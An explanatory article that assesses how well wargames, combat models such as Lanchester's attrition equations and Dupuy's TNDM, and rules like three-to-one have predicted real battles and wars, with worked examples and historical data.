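# How well wargames and combat simulations have predicted real wars

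## What it means for a wargame or model to predict a war

Wargames and combat simulations are ways of working out how a war might go without fighting it. Modern military games descend from the map games that Prussian officers trained on in the nineteenth century, in which umpires decided what each side could see and the losses from each clash. Armed forces, governments and scholars now use such games, along with equations, computer programs and hand calculation, to help them write war plans, choose weapons and teach officers. Military professionals have argued for more than a century about how well the results match the wars that follow, which is a separate question from whether the work was useful. The answer also matters because two enemies who trusted the same forecast might use it to settle their dispute without fighting.

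### Games, exercises, models and calculations

*Defense Analysis* (2023), an audit of Pentagon gaming by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines wargames as representations of conflict in which people make decisions and then deal with the consequences. A sponsor with a problem pays for the game, and a team designs it, runs it and writes a report. The players start with a map, a scenario and a list of forces for each side, usually called Blue for one's own side and Red for the enemy. The game produces a story of moves and countermoves and some knowledge of why the players made them. Some games involve a few people around a table for a few hours. Others are much larger, such as a Navy game about supplying a scattered fleet that GAO's auditors watched in May 2022, which had more than 200 participants from over 40 organizations.

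In a wargame, an umpire or team of umpires decides what happens when Blue's ships meet Red's. Rubel (2006), who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes two kinds of umpiring in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Under rigid umpiring, written rules settle every clash. The umpire compares Blue's attack strength with Red's defense strength, perhaps rolls a die, and looks up the result in a table. Under free umpiring, the umpires use their own judgment, and sometimes they work backward from a situation that the sponsor wants the players to face. In one of Rubel's examples, umpires sink several ships only to see how the players handle reports of the loss. An analyst who later treated those sinkings as evidence about the ships would be misled. Rubel concludes that a freely umpired game cannot show who would win.

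A field exercise sends real troops, ships and aircraft through a simulated operation. It trains people and produces measurements under conditions closer to war than those of a map-based wargame, though still some way from the real thing. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, cites research that found soldiers shoot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and about ten times worse in exercises than on a firing range.

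A combat model has no players. The game designer Perla complains in *So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar* that defense analysts call such models wargames. The analyst enters the numbers of troops and weapons, their ranges and hit rates, the terrain and each side's orders. Equations or a program then calculate losses, movement and a winner. In a deterministic model, the same inputs always give the same result. Other models draw random numbers, and the analyst runs them many times to see the spread of results.

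Campaign analysis is a calculation, by hand or with a simple model, of how one particular operation would turn out, with its assumptions in plain view. Curry, a historian of wargaming who republishes declassified games, gives what amounts to a small example. In 1980 a Soviet tank division on the attack needed 1,073 tons of supplies a day and had 1,500 vehicles to carry them. Before the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 it had only 250. Curry concludes that until the mid-1970s a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days, provided that NATO's armies stood and fought. Anyone who disagrees can see which number to attack. (Curry noticed the problem while playing a hobby game in which players must move their supplies by truck, so the methods do feed one another.)

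### What there is to predict

A forecast about a war can concern the winner, the duration, the losses, the enemy's moves or the political result, and a method can predict one of these well and another badly.

In an invented case, Northland plans to invade Southland and replace its government. A combat model predicts that Northland will take the capital in 14 days and suffer 3,000 casualties. Northland's officers also play a wargame, in which the Southland players abandon the capital, scatter their army into the hills and refuse every offer of terms. The umpires put Northland's casualties in taking the capital at 9,000. When the war is fought, the capital falls on day 15, after 3,200 Northland casualties. Southland's army goes into the hills, and after four years of ambushes Northland withdraws and the old government returns.

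The model predicted the march on the capital almost perfectly but was useless for predicting the war as a whole. The wargame overstated casualties almost threefold, but the officers who played it had seen what the enemy would do, which mattered more. Even who won depends on when you judge it, since Northland was winning in the first month and Southland in the fourth year.

Something like this split is to be expected. Losses and rates of advance depend partly on physical quantities that analysts can measure, at least roughly. But a modeler has to write in the enemy's choices beforehand, while in a wargame an opposing player makes them. Political results are hard for both methods. Rubel points out that every game has a fixed end, so players don't have to plan for what comes after it, and that designers of military games often trim the politics so that the fighting can go ahead.

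### Forecasts, hindcasts and scores

A forecast is a statement about an outcome made before anyone knows the outcome. A hindcast is a run of a model on a past battle whose result the modeler knows. Validation means checking a model's outputs against real combat, always for a particular purpose. A standard definition that Rubel quotes requires satisfactory accuracy within the model's domain and for its intended use, so a model good enough for comparing two tanks may not be good enough for predicting an invasion.

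Perla writes that models "at their best, predict the past." Hindcasts are easier to find than forecasts, but they deserve less credit because the modeler knows the answer and can adjust the inputs, sometimes without noticing, until the model reproduces it. With enough adjustable numbers, a model can match every past battle and still fail to predict the next one.

Wargame designers have plenty of room to adjust their numbers. Curry compared how four sets of Cold War rules treated a Soviet T-62 tank firing at a stationary British Chieftain tank from 750 meters. The chance of hitting and destroying the Chieftain was 96% in a British Army game, 69% in the American game Firefight, 50% in Canada's Contact! and 6% in the US Army's Dunn Kempf. Turn length cannot explain the whole spread, since Contact! and Dunn Kempf both used 30-second turns. Officers learned tactics from all four games, though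 at most one of the figures can have been close to the truth.

Scoring a forecast fairly starts with a written record, made before the event, that states the forecast in definite terms and with a date. Curry's article unintentionally shows why the date matters. A 2003 board game, Millennium Wars: Ukraine, assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would immediately send as many to oppose them. Writing in 2020, when the only war to compare it with was the small one in the Donbas region, Curry judged the scale "completely wrong." Two years later Russia invaded with a force of about that size or somewhat larger, but NATO sent no troops to fight it. Because nobody had set a deadline for the forecast, we can't say whether the game's designer was right about the size of Russia's army.

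The forecast also needs a probability or a range. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) collects papers by experienced American gamers. In one, the analyst John Hanley observes that modelers rarely give a margin of error. He borrows a rule of thumb from older military research, which multiplies the typical error of one variable by the square root of the number of variables. For a model with 5,000 random variables, each about 10% off, that gives 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7, so Hanley takes the model's answer to be good only to within a factor of seven. A forecast of 3,000 casualties would then mean anything from about 430 to 21,000. The rule is crude, because errors tend to cancel when a model adds many quantities together and to compound when it multiplies them, but it is less crude than giving a single figure with no range.

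Forecasts stated as probabilities can be graded with a proper score, such as the widely used Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. A score means little without a comparison to a simple method's score on the same questions. If the larger army wins seven wars in ten, a forecaster who knows only that and always gives the larger army a 70% chance will average 0.21. If forecasts from an expensive series of games also average 0.21, the games have not improved on this simple rule's score.

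### Why the record is hard to score

Much of the evidence is secret. GAO notes that the Pentagon's wargames are usually classified. Two officials involved in the Joint Staff's gaming work wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point about a repository of more than 750 past and planned games, open to Defense Department personnel on a secret network. Curry reports that most Cold War games about whole campaigns are still classified, lost or otherwise unavailable. The public can examine only what somebody chose to release, and outsiders cannot tell whether the released games did better or worse than the rest.

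Most of the wars in these games also never happen. The Joint Staff's fund for wargaming supported 54 games between May 2016 and August 2018, and 68% of the scenarios concerned China or Russia, neither of which the United States has fought since. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, spent decades preparing for a war in Germany that never happened. China has not invaded Taiwan so far. Curry's arithmetic about the trucks looks sound, and if it is, the Cold War games that ignored the shortage were badly wrong, though no battle will ever confirm or refute this.

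Each war happens only once. Rubel recalls a classroom game in which a small Red force smashed a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row, a chance of about three in ten thousand. Had it been a real battle, a sound forecast of a Blue victory would have looked foolish, and no one could have rerun the battle to show that the result was a fluke. Games usually run only once as well. Hanley compares a single play to one baseball game, which cannot be used to predict the score of the next. Repeating a game does not fully solve the problem because, as Perla says, people who have played it have learned from it and are no longer the same players. The only way around this is to pool many forecasts about many wars.

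Successes are also easier to remember than failures. Hanley lists games that predicted the outcome of the Russo-Japanese War and the 1968 Tet offensive in Vietnam, but does not count the games that predicted events that never happened. In August, War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, again cited Admiral Nimitz's remark that prewar games had left few surprises in the Pacific War.

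A wargame's warning is hard to score when people act on it. In April 2018 the head of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, told Congress that a wargame had revealed critical weaknesses and "drove changes in how we plan for attrition." If American transports later cross an ocean under threat and lose few ships, nobody will know whether the game was too pessimistic or the changes worked. Ignored warnings are easier to check. At a Japanese staff game before the battle of Midway in 1942, somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones. By Rubel's account the planners seem to have ignored the question, and American carriers did ambush the Japanese carriers. The cases available for scoring therefore come disproportionately from organizations that ignored warnings. It would help if gamers stated the condition on each warning (*if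 the plan stays as it is, expect heavy losses at sea*), so that later readers could tell whether the warning had been tested.

### Whether games should face this test at all

A combat model exists to produce numbers, so it is fair to check them against real wars. Many wargamers object to treating games the same way, and the debate continues. In *Can War Games Predict Wars?*, a November podcast, Schneider and Kofman (2026) discussed why games so often confirm what their sponsors already believe and how games fail to account for political will.

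Rubel considers knowledge valid when it helps somebody solve a problem. Most games are about the future, so what the players learn has to help in a future situation. A commander who has learned something true about that situation should choose better than one who is guessing, and to that extent the knowledge predicts. Rubel therefore calls its predictive value "critical." But thousands of small accidents that no commander controls also shape a war, and a right decision can still end in defeat, so a game "can never be truly predictive." It can give players an indication of what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. War on the Rocks' *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone* similarly says that a game can reveal the incentives in a situation, but what follows still depends on human choices.

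Rubel is right that a game about the future has to be judged by what would actually happen. A game that leaves officers believing in a plan that would fail has done harm, even if they enjoyed it. His argument that accidents make games "never truly predictive" is weaker, because accidents rule out certainty but not forecasts that give probabilities. Weather forecasters also face uncertainty, and they still score their forecasts. Treating a game's results as indications carries another risk. If a game indicates only possibilities, almost any later event will match one of them, and no event could count against the game.

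Charles Edward Gehrke goes further in a *Naval War College Review* article, which the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) quotes at length and with approval in *The Use and Abuse of War Games*. Gehrke calls the demand for prediction a "category error." Analysts build models to isolate variables and measure their effects, whereas game designers deliberately combine political, military and human factors because real decisions involve them all at once. Judging a game as a forecast treats human judgment and the enemy's adaptation as noise, when the purpose of playing is to reveal them. In Gehrke's view, a game's real product is threat recognition, as players learn what looks dangerous to each side, and why, when time is short and information is poor. A game succeeds if it exposes an unexamined assumption. Gehrke also argues that institutions would hardly have kept playing games for over a century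 if prediction were the purpose, since games have repeatedly failed to anticipate particular wars. An article from the Hoover Institution likewise denies that the US Navy's celebrated games of the 1920s and 1930s succeeded as tools of prediction.

The argument from history is the weakest part, because institutions keep practices going for many reasons. Rubel notes that sponsors use wargames to win support for a concept or to introduce organizations to each other, and that office politics often decides whether a game counts as a success. There is also little evidence that wargames meet Gehrke's own standard. Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* quotes the claim that there is "little to no empirical research" showing that wargaming promotes learning. *IPME 2024 Wargaming Preferences* found that students who played a Naval War College game appreciated its value for learning, but this doesn't show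 whether they became any better at spotting a threat.

A deeper difficulty is that recognizing threats involves forecasting. Gehrke wants players to learn to anticipate how others will respond to real dangers, and their expectations can be right or wrong. An officer who comes out of a game seeing ambushes everywhere has not improved. To judge that officer, one would count missed threats and false alarms, which requires knowing what happened.

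Gehrke is clearly right that the bare result of a single game, such as "Blue won," is a poor forecast, especially when the umpires were free to decide it. Perla also warns against the planner who announces that "we proved that in the wargame." In the papers that Downes-Martin and colleagues collected, Perla argues that "Games do not predict—people do." That suggests a test both camps could accept. Players would write down their estimates of a coming war before and after the game, and researchers would compare both sets with the estimates of similar people who never played. If games sharpen the sense of threat, as Gehrke believes, the later estimates should be more accurate.

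## Attrition equations tested on real battles

Many combat models calculate losses with equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed in 1914 to show why a modern army should concentrate its forces. M. Osipov published a similar theory in Russia in 1915, based on the results of many past battles. The equations are a good place to start checking predictions because they are short enough for anyone to see their assumptions, and researchers have compared them with daily casualty records.

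### The square law and the linear law

Lanchester's square law describes aimed fire, in which every fighter can see the enemy, picks a target and moves on to another when it falls. A side's loss rate then depends only on how many enemies are shooting at it and how well they shoot. If R Red fighters are still in action and each puts r Blue fighters out of action per hour, Blue loses rR fighters per hour. Likewise, if B Blue fighters are still in action and each puts b Red fighters out of action per hour, Red loses bB fighters per hour.

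*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) defines a side's fighting strength as its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is bB² for Blue and rR² for Red. As the two sides lose fighters, both strengths fall at the same rate, 2brBR. The difference between them therefore stays constant, and the side that starts with the greater strength wins.

Suppose 1,000 Blue fighters meet 800 Red fighters of equal skill. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,000² − 800², or 360,000. When the last Red fighter falls, the square of Blue's remaining number must equal 360,000, so 600 Blue fighters survive. Blue destroys a force of 800 while losing 400 because its advantage grows as the fight goes on. If each fighter puts a tenth of an enemy out of action per hour, 920 Blue fighters face 700 Red after one hour, and 850 face 608 after two. Blue started with 1.25 fighters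 for each Red fighter and now has about 1.4.

The linear law describes fighting in which extra numbers cannot combine against a single target. Lanchester had in mind ancient battles, which he pictured as a series of duels. The law also covers artillery firing blindly into an area, where each shell hits more people if more people are there. Blue's loss rate is then rRB and Red's is bBR, where r and b now stand for the effect of each fighter on each enemy present. The ratio of the two loss rates is r to b however large the armies are, so bB − rR stays constant. With equal skill, each side loses one fighter for every enemy it removes, and 200 of Blue's 1,000 fighters survive the battle.

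A modeler who picks the wrong law can get the wrong winner. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many fighters, but the other's are three times as effective. Suppose 1,000 Blue fighters face 2,000 less effective Red fighters. Under the square law, Blue's strength is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million, against Red's 4 million, and Red wins with 1,000 fighters left. Under the same law, Blue wins if it can fight the two halves of Red's army one at a time, with 816 fighters left after the first battle and 577 after the second. Under the linear law, Blue wins with 333 fighters left whether or not Red divides its forces.

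Later researchers wrote a general form that includes both laws, in which Blue's loss rate is a × R^p × B^q. The exponent p measures how strongly losses rise with the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they rise with one's own. Setting p to 1 and q to 0 gives the square law, and setting both to 1 gives the linear law. Setting p to 0 and q to 1 gives the logarithmic law, in which losses depend only on a side's own numbers, as they might if disease or desertion caused most of them. An analyst can search for the exponents that best match a battle instead of assuming one of these laws.

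### What the battle records show

For a long time there was little data to test the equations against, because older records usually give each army's strength only at the beginning and end of a battle. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) explain in *Putting the art before the force* that an analyst with only these figures for one battle can adjust the two coefficients until either the square law or the linear law gives the right totals, so the battle supports both laws equally. Pooling many battles helps only if they differed in nothing but the size of the armies. Pincombe and colleagues count more than 700 theoretical developments of the equations in over ninety years, but no successful validation on a complex land battle.

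Weiss studied the American Civil War in *Combat Models and Historical Data* (1966) and found that Lanchester's equations had only limited application. He also modeled the chance of winning as depending only on each army's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its strength. The basic equations omit this factor because the armies in them fight to the last man.

In 1954, J. H. Engel made the first test of Lanchester's square law on daily figures, using the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) reran the test. The Americans landed 54,000 troops on the first day and 19,000 more within a week, against 21,500 Japanese. Engel assumed that no Japanese remained at the end. He divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths and got 0.0106, meaning that 100 Americans put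 about one Japanese soldier out of action per day. No daily Japanese figures exist, so he used this rate to estimate how many defenders were left each day, and from that worked out that 100 Japanese put about five Americans out of action per day. The American strengths he calculated from these rates were so close to the real ones that he judged the fit by eye.

Stymfal measured the fit with R², a score on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. Engel's model scored 0.994. But the logarithmic law scored 0.94, the linear law scored 0.90, and models with a wide range of other exponents scored above 0.99.

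The measure inflates all of their scores because it compares the number of Americans in action each day, and much of the change in that number comes from reinforcements, which the modeler enters by hand. On Stymfal's daily figures, a rule that subtracts 580 Americans every day, regardless of the size of either army, scores about 0.91, which is higher than the linear law's score. The Iwo Jima data are consistent with the square law, but they rule out few alternatives.

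Better data came from the Ardennes campaign, which included the German offensive of December 1944 and the Allied counterattack. The US Army had daily records of both sides compiled to help test its campaign models. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, combined people and weapons into a single strength for each army, counting a soldier as 1, an armored personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. He fitted the equations to ten days of the fighting by trying a grid of values for the coefficients and exponents and keeping the set with the smallest squared errors. The linear law fit best. Two of his four models also included a factor for which side was attacking, though Bracken acknowledges that this factor is generally unknown before a war.

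In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), Fricker then used regression to fit the equations to the whole campaign and added air sorties. Neither the linear nor the square law fit, and a side's losses were more closely related to its own numbers than to the enemy's. A third analyst, Hartley, found a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws in the same records. The three analysts got different results from the same battle, depending on which days they included and how they fitted the equations.

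Lucas and Turkes (2004) explained why in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. They examined how well a broad range of exponents fit data from the Ardennes and from Kursk, the tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1943. Many combinations fit about equally well, so small changes in method could greatly change which one fit best. None of the three laws fit particularly well or consistently beat the others. Pincombe and colleagues report R² values from this work of around 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, so the equations left roughly 70% and 90% of the variation in daily losses unexplained.

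One problem was that these tests counted troops who were not fighting. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) divided the Kursk records by what each unit was doing each day and refitted Lanchester's laws with Bracken's weights.

| R² at Kursk | All combat units | Units in contact with the enemy | Units actually fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
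| Logarithmic law | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Square law | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.22 |

Counting only the units that fought makes a large difference. If every soldier and weapon is also weighted equally, the linear law reaches 0.62, the best result for a basic law at Kursk as a whole. This method would have been hard to use for prediction because a planner doesn't know in advance which units will fight on a given day.

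In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), Lucas and Dinges split Kursk into phases, such as the German attack on prepared defenses and the later withdrawal. According to Pincombe and colleagues, all three Lanchester laws then scored around 0.8, as did a method that ignored the equations and used the average daily loss in each phase. Knowing the size of each force therefore added almost nothing once the analyst knew the type of fighting.

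Dinges's tables show how this happened. On July 11 the Soviets had about 453,000 combat troops in the southern part of the battle and lost 7,754. The next day they had 434,000 and lost 19,422. The Germans had about 300,000 on both days. But on July 12 the Soviets counterattacked with their armored reserve near the town of Prokhorovka.

Pincombe and colleagues also found that, for most of the battle of Kursk, the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers there were. Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers to represent the amount of fire. Soviet daily losses closely followed the weight of German small-arms ammunition used multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, with a correlation of 0.89. This isn't strong support for the linear law, because the law uses the number of German soldiers instead of the ammunition they fired.

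MacKay expects poor fits. The square law assumes constant slaughter without tactics, and people rarely keep good records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller fights. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it also means that the law applies best to battles with records too poor to test it. In these tests, neither basic law works as a general description of land battles. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that helped build the Kursk database, says "they failed" when applied to Kursk and the Ardennes.

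### Why a good fit is not a forecast

Even a perfect fit to these battles would have been a hindcast, made with knowledge of the outcome. Engel's first step used total Japanese losses, which he knew only because the battle was over. A planner in January 1945 would have had to get both coefficients from another source, and the casualty estimate depends heavily on them. Under the simplifying assumption that all 73,000 Americans landed at once, Engel's coefficients give about 18,600 American casualties, not far from the real figure of about 20,900. If the planner had guessed that each Japanese soldier was twice as effective, the same equations would have given about 48,800.

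Coefficients fitted to one battle do not fit others well. Dinges reports that Turkes had earlier tried Bracken's and Fricker's Ardennes values on Kursk, and they did not fit. This is the closest any of these studies came to testing a forecast. Because the best-fitting exponents vary so greatly, MacKay similarly judges that the general form is "of little use in advance prediction" of a particular battle.

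Giving the analyst more freedom can improve the fit while making the model less believable. Dinges used a computer to search for the weapon weights that best matched the losses of all combat units at Kursk, which raised R² from 0.11 to 0.32. With these weights, an artillery piece counted as much as 615 soldiers and a tank only as much as one, although Kursk was a major tank battle. The fitted exponents were near 6.8, so doubling the enemy's strength would multiply a side's losses more than a hundredfold.

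An army could instead estimate the coefficients in the first days of a battle and forecast the rest. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists early battlefield observations as one source for them, along with data from past engagements. Dinges's figures allow a rough test of this approach. From July 5 to 11, the Soviets lost an average of 9,755 troops a day. When fitted to that week and given the true strengths of both armies afterward, the three laws forecast between about 8,400 and 9,600 losses a day for the next week. The Soviets actually lost 19,422 troops on the first day and then about 5,100 a day. The errors partly cancel over the week, for which the laws forecast 59,000 to 67,000 losses and the Soviets suffered about 50,000. A weekly forecast like this might be useful to a medical service, but the daily forecasts would not help a commander who wanted to know what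 would happen the next day.

### Comparing options, and when more troops lose

*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) reports that few modelers claim to predict actual outcomes, but many say their models are good at relative prediction, or showing which of two forces or weapons would do better. This defense is reasonable because a coefficient that is 30% too high is too high for both options, so the ranking may still be right. MacKay adds that people who teach tactics value the equations because they prompt careful thought about the conditions of a fight.

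However, the ranking can depend on which law is used. Suppose an army can afford either 10% more soldiers or weapons that are 10% more effective. Under the square law, the extra soldiers raise its fighting strength by 21%, while the better weapons raise it by only 10%. Under the linear law, the two choices are equally good. The battle records don't establish which law to use, so they can't show whether the extra soldiers are the better choice.

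Relative prediction also requires that adding forces to one side never makes its result worse. Lanchester's basic equations meet this condition, because a larger B always means a larger bB². But most large models also contain decision rules, such as when to call for reinforcements. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) showed in a RAND report that such rules can break the condition even in a very simple model.

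In an invented example battle, each fighter puts 0.2 enemies out of action per day. Blue starts with 800 fighters and has one reserve of 250. Blue's commander checks the numbers every morning and calls the reserve if Red has at least 1.25 times as many fighters as Blue. The reserve arrives the next morning.

If Red starts with 990 troops, the ratio of Red to Blue is just under 1.25 and Blue does not call for its reserve. The first day leaves 602 Blue troops against 830 Red. Blue now calls, but has to fight a second day alone, which leaves 436 against about 710. The reserve brings Blue up to only 686, and Red goes on to win. If Red starts with 1,000, Blue calls at once. The first day leaves 600 against 840, then the reserve brings Blue up to 850, and Blue wins. Red loses with ten more troops because they make Blue call for its reserve a day earlier. With 1,100 troops, Red wins again.

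This example applies one rule once, whereas the RAND model, which used the square law, let both sides call for reinforcements repeatedly, or withdraw, depending on the state of the battle. Each decision changed the numbers that triggered the next one, so tiny differences at the start could change who won. Mathematicians call this sensitivity chaos. When Blue starts with 450 troops in the model, the winner switches many times as Red's starting force rises from 700 to 1,800. Dewar and colleagues found that such reversals can be widespread and can also occur in larger, more complex models.

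A single run of such a model is poor evidence that one option is better than another, because the difference might vanish or reverse if either army had a few more soldiers. It is safer to vary the inputs slightly over many runs and report how often each side wins, which usually smooths out most of the reversals. The modeler's judgment still matters. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) showed that the results can depend substantially on which parts of the model the analyst randomizes and by how much.

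In RAND's invented case, Red's extra troops backfire only because Blue's commander follows a fixed rule, so the finding does not show that real battles are chaotic, though they may be. A real commander who saw 990 enemies approaching would probably not wait for ten more before reacting. A chaotic model can also give stable answers for some starting numbers. When Blue starts with 900 troops in the RAND model, Red loses with fewer than about 2,800 troops and wins with more. An analyst can check whether the result for a planned operation is stable by changing the starting numbers a little and running the model again.

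## Models calibrated on past battles and wars

Lanchester's equations use one coefficient for each side to represent everything except the size of its force, and the coefficients from the Ardennes did not fit Kursk. Trevor Dupuy, an American army colonel and military historian, tried to break the coefficient into separate factors. He gave each type of weapon a score and each condition of battle, such as hilly ground or surprise, a multiplier, and adjusted these values to fit the battles in his files. If the same values hold for many battles, an analyst can use them to make a prediction before the next one.

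### How Dupuy's models work

Dupuy built his Quantified Judgment Model mainly on division-sized battles from World War II and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Its successor is the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, or TNDM. In both models, a weapon's score depends on how fast it fires, how many people one shot can hit, and its range, accuracy and reliability. Dupuy divided the score by a factor for how widely troops of the period spread out, since a shell kills fewer people when they stand farther apart. The analyst adds up the scores of a side's weapons to get its strength, then multiplies by factors for terrain, posture, surprise and other conditions to get its combat power. The models predict a win for the side with clearly more combat power, and a draw when the two sides are nearly equal.

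In a simplified example with invented scores and multipliers, Blue attacks with 2,000 rifles, 20 artillery pieces and 22 tanks. Red defends with 1,000 rifles, 12 artillery pieces and 10 tanks. If a rifle scores 0.2, an artillery piece 150 and a tank 300, Blue's strength is 10,000 and Red's is 5,000. But Red's troops have dug in, which multiplies their strength by 1.5, and they hold a line of hills, which multiplies it by another 1.3. Red's combat power is therefore 9,750, the ratio of Blue's power to Red's is 1.03, and the model predicts a draw. If Blue takes Red by surprise, and this multiplies Blue's strength by 1.3, Blue's combat power rises to 13,000. The ratio is then 1.33, and the model predicts that Blue wins.

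The last multiplier is the combat effectiveness value (CEV), which measures how well one side fights compared with the other once everything else is counted. If Red's troops are 1.5 times as effective as Blue's, Red's combat power rises to 14,625, the ratio falls to 0.89, and Red holds the hills after all. The TNDM calculates the CEV from a past battle, since it can't be worked out from a list of equipment. The model compares the battle's actual result with the one implied by the ratio of combat power. The result includes casualties, ground gained and how far each side accomplished its mission, which the analyst scores on a ten-point scale.

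### Testing the TNDM on 76 small battles

Dupuy thought that only history could validate a combat model, because soldiers in exercises are not afraid of dying. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), he proposed that a valid model should get success or failure right about four times in five. Its average losses and rates of advance over five battles should also be within a factor of about 1.5 of the real averages.

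After Dupuy's death in 1995, his institute tested the TNDM on fights between battalions (units of several hundred soldiers). *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (Lawrence, 1997) covers 76 engagements fought between 1918 and 1983, from Belleau Wood in France to the Falklands and Angola. The staff used battles that historians had already documented, so the sample was not random. They made no calibration runs first, but they multiplied all the model's predicted World War I losses by 4 because they knew from experience that the predictions would otherwise be far too low. A colleague ran the model and Lawrence judged the output, but both worked for the institute, which sold the model, so the test was only partly independent.

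The model simulated each battle twice. The first run treated both sides' troops as equally good, and it gave the right result (a win for the attacker, a win for the defender or a draw) in 52 battles, or 68%. Always predicting a win for the larger side would have been right in 51, or 67%.

The model did worst on World War I, which it was not designed for. It was right in 57% of those battles, while always picking the larger side would have been right in 74%. For the 53 later battles, Lawrence's percentages imply about 39 correct results for the model and 34 for picking the larger side, an encouraging improvement but a small one of only five battles.

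With a CEV included, the second run was right in 84% of all the battles and 97% of those after 1945. These figures are circular, because the staff had worked out each battle's CEV from its real result and then used it in the run of the same battle. Lawrence acknowledges that the exercise would be meaningless if the CEVs did not stay fairly consistent between engagements.

The second run still got some winners wrong because a CEV has to account for casualties as well as victory. In the first run, the attackers correctly won at Mayache Ravine and La Neuville, two American attacks in 1918. But the German defenders had lost surprisingly few men, so the calculation rated them as better fighters, and the second run no longer showed them losing.

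The casualty estimates were poor. The Dupuy Institute gives average predicted losses of 5.75% for attackers and 17.93% for defenders, against real averages of 9.50% and 26.59%. Real losses were 1.65 and 1.48 times the predicted ones, so by Dupuy's standard the model failed for attackers and only just passed for defenders. Predictions for single battles could be much further off. The typical error for attackers was nearly 11 percentage points, more than attackers lost on average. At Tu-Vu in Indochina, the model predicted 208 casualties for the Viet Minh attackers, who suffered about 1,200, and 140 for the Moroccan defenders, who suffered about 250.

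Lawrence then looked for what the bad estimates had in common. The TNDM cuts losses in proportion to time, so a three-hour battle gets an eighth of a full day's casualties, but short battles were bloodier than that. Lawrence corrected for this by treating every battle of less than four hours as if it had lasted four. Battles involving the Japanese also caused far more casualties on both sides than the model predicted, and multiplying its estimates by 2.5 corrected this. The same multiplier partly or wholly explained 15 of the 20 worst underestimates for battles after 1945, most of them involving Vietnamese communist forces. This is better evidence than an ordinary fit, because the multiplier came from one set of battles and worked on another. But Lawrence chose which armies should get the multiplier after seeing the casualties, so the choice can only be tested on new battles.

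### When a CEV can be part of a forecast

A CEV is a fair input if the analyst takes it from earlier battles between the same armies and writes it down before the next one. In the Falklands War of 1982, the model needed a British CEV of 2.4 to reproduce the British victory at Goose Green. For the British victories in the hills around Port Stanley two weeks later, values of 1.7 at Two Sisters, 2.3 at Mount Longdon and 1.9 at Tumbledown were enough. An analyst who had used the Goose Green value for these later battles would presumably have predicted all three victories, which the model missed when it treated the troops as equal.

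At Belleau Wood, the same method of carrying a CEV from one fight to the next would have made the forecast worse. In the test, the US Marines had a CEV of 1.5 over the Germans at Hill 142, but the Germans had one of 2.3 over the Marines in the first attack on the west of the wood.

An army's effectiveness also changes over time. Lawrence finds the Marines' advantage in 1918 believable because German morale was falling by then, so a value from 1914 would have overrated the Germans. The CEV also reflects whatever the model leaves out. The Dupuy Institute concedes that this includes logistics, so an army short of fuel will appear to fight badly. If the fuel arrives before the next battle, the old value will be wrong even though the soldiers are the same.

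A first war between two armies is the hardest case because there are no earlier battles between them to consult. The analyst has to borrow a value from other wars and judge how similar the armies are, as Dupuy had to do before the 1991 Gulf War. The model's result then depends heavily on the analyst's opinion of the two armies. The analyst can at least disclose this and run the model with a range of values.

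### The three-to-one rule

Many officers learn the simpler rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. A 2014 US Army manual stated that defenders have historically had a better than 50% chance of defeating a force about three times as strong.

*Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* (Helmbold and Khan, 1986), a study for the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, used a database of 601 battles from 1600 to 1973 that Dupuy's researchers had compiled. Helmbold and Khan had troop numbers for 598 of the battles.

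| Attacker's troops for each defender | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.33 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 45 | 47% |
| 0.67 to 1.5 | 246 | 58% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 196 | 63% |
| More than 3 | 106 | 74% |

Attackers with less than a three-to-one advantage won 290 of 492 battles, or 59%. With more than three to one they won 74%, so the larger advantage helped but was neither necessary nor sufficient for victory. Helmbold and Khan call the force ratio an inadequate predictor of victory. A much better indicator was the fraction of its troops the attacker lost divided by the fraction the defender lost, but this is known only after the battle.

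The two analysts also tested the common modeling assumption that an army gives up after losing a certain fraction of its troops, and found that the battles did not support it. They noted more than 400 problems in the database, including an Egyptian attack recorded as ending in withdrawal "with heavy losses" of 2.1%.

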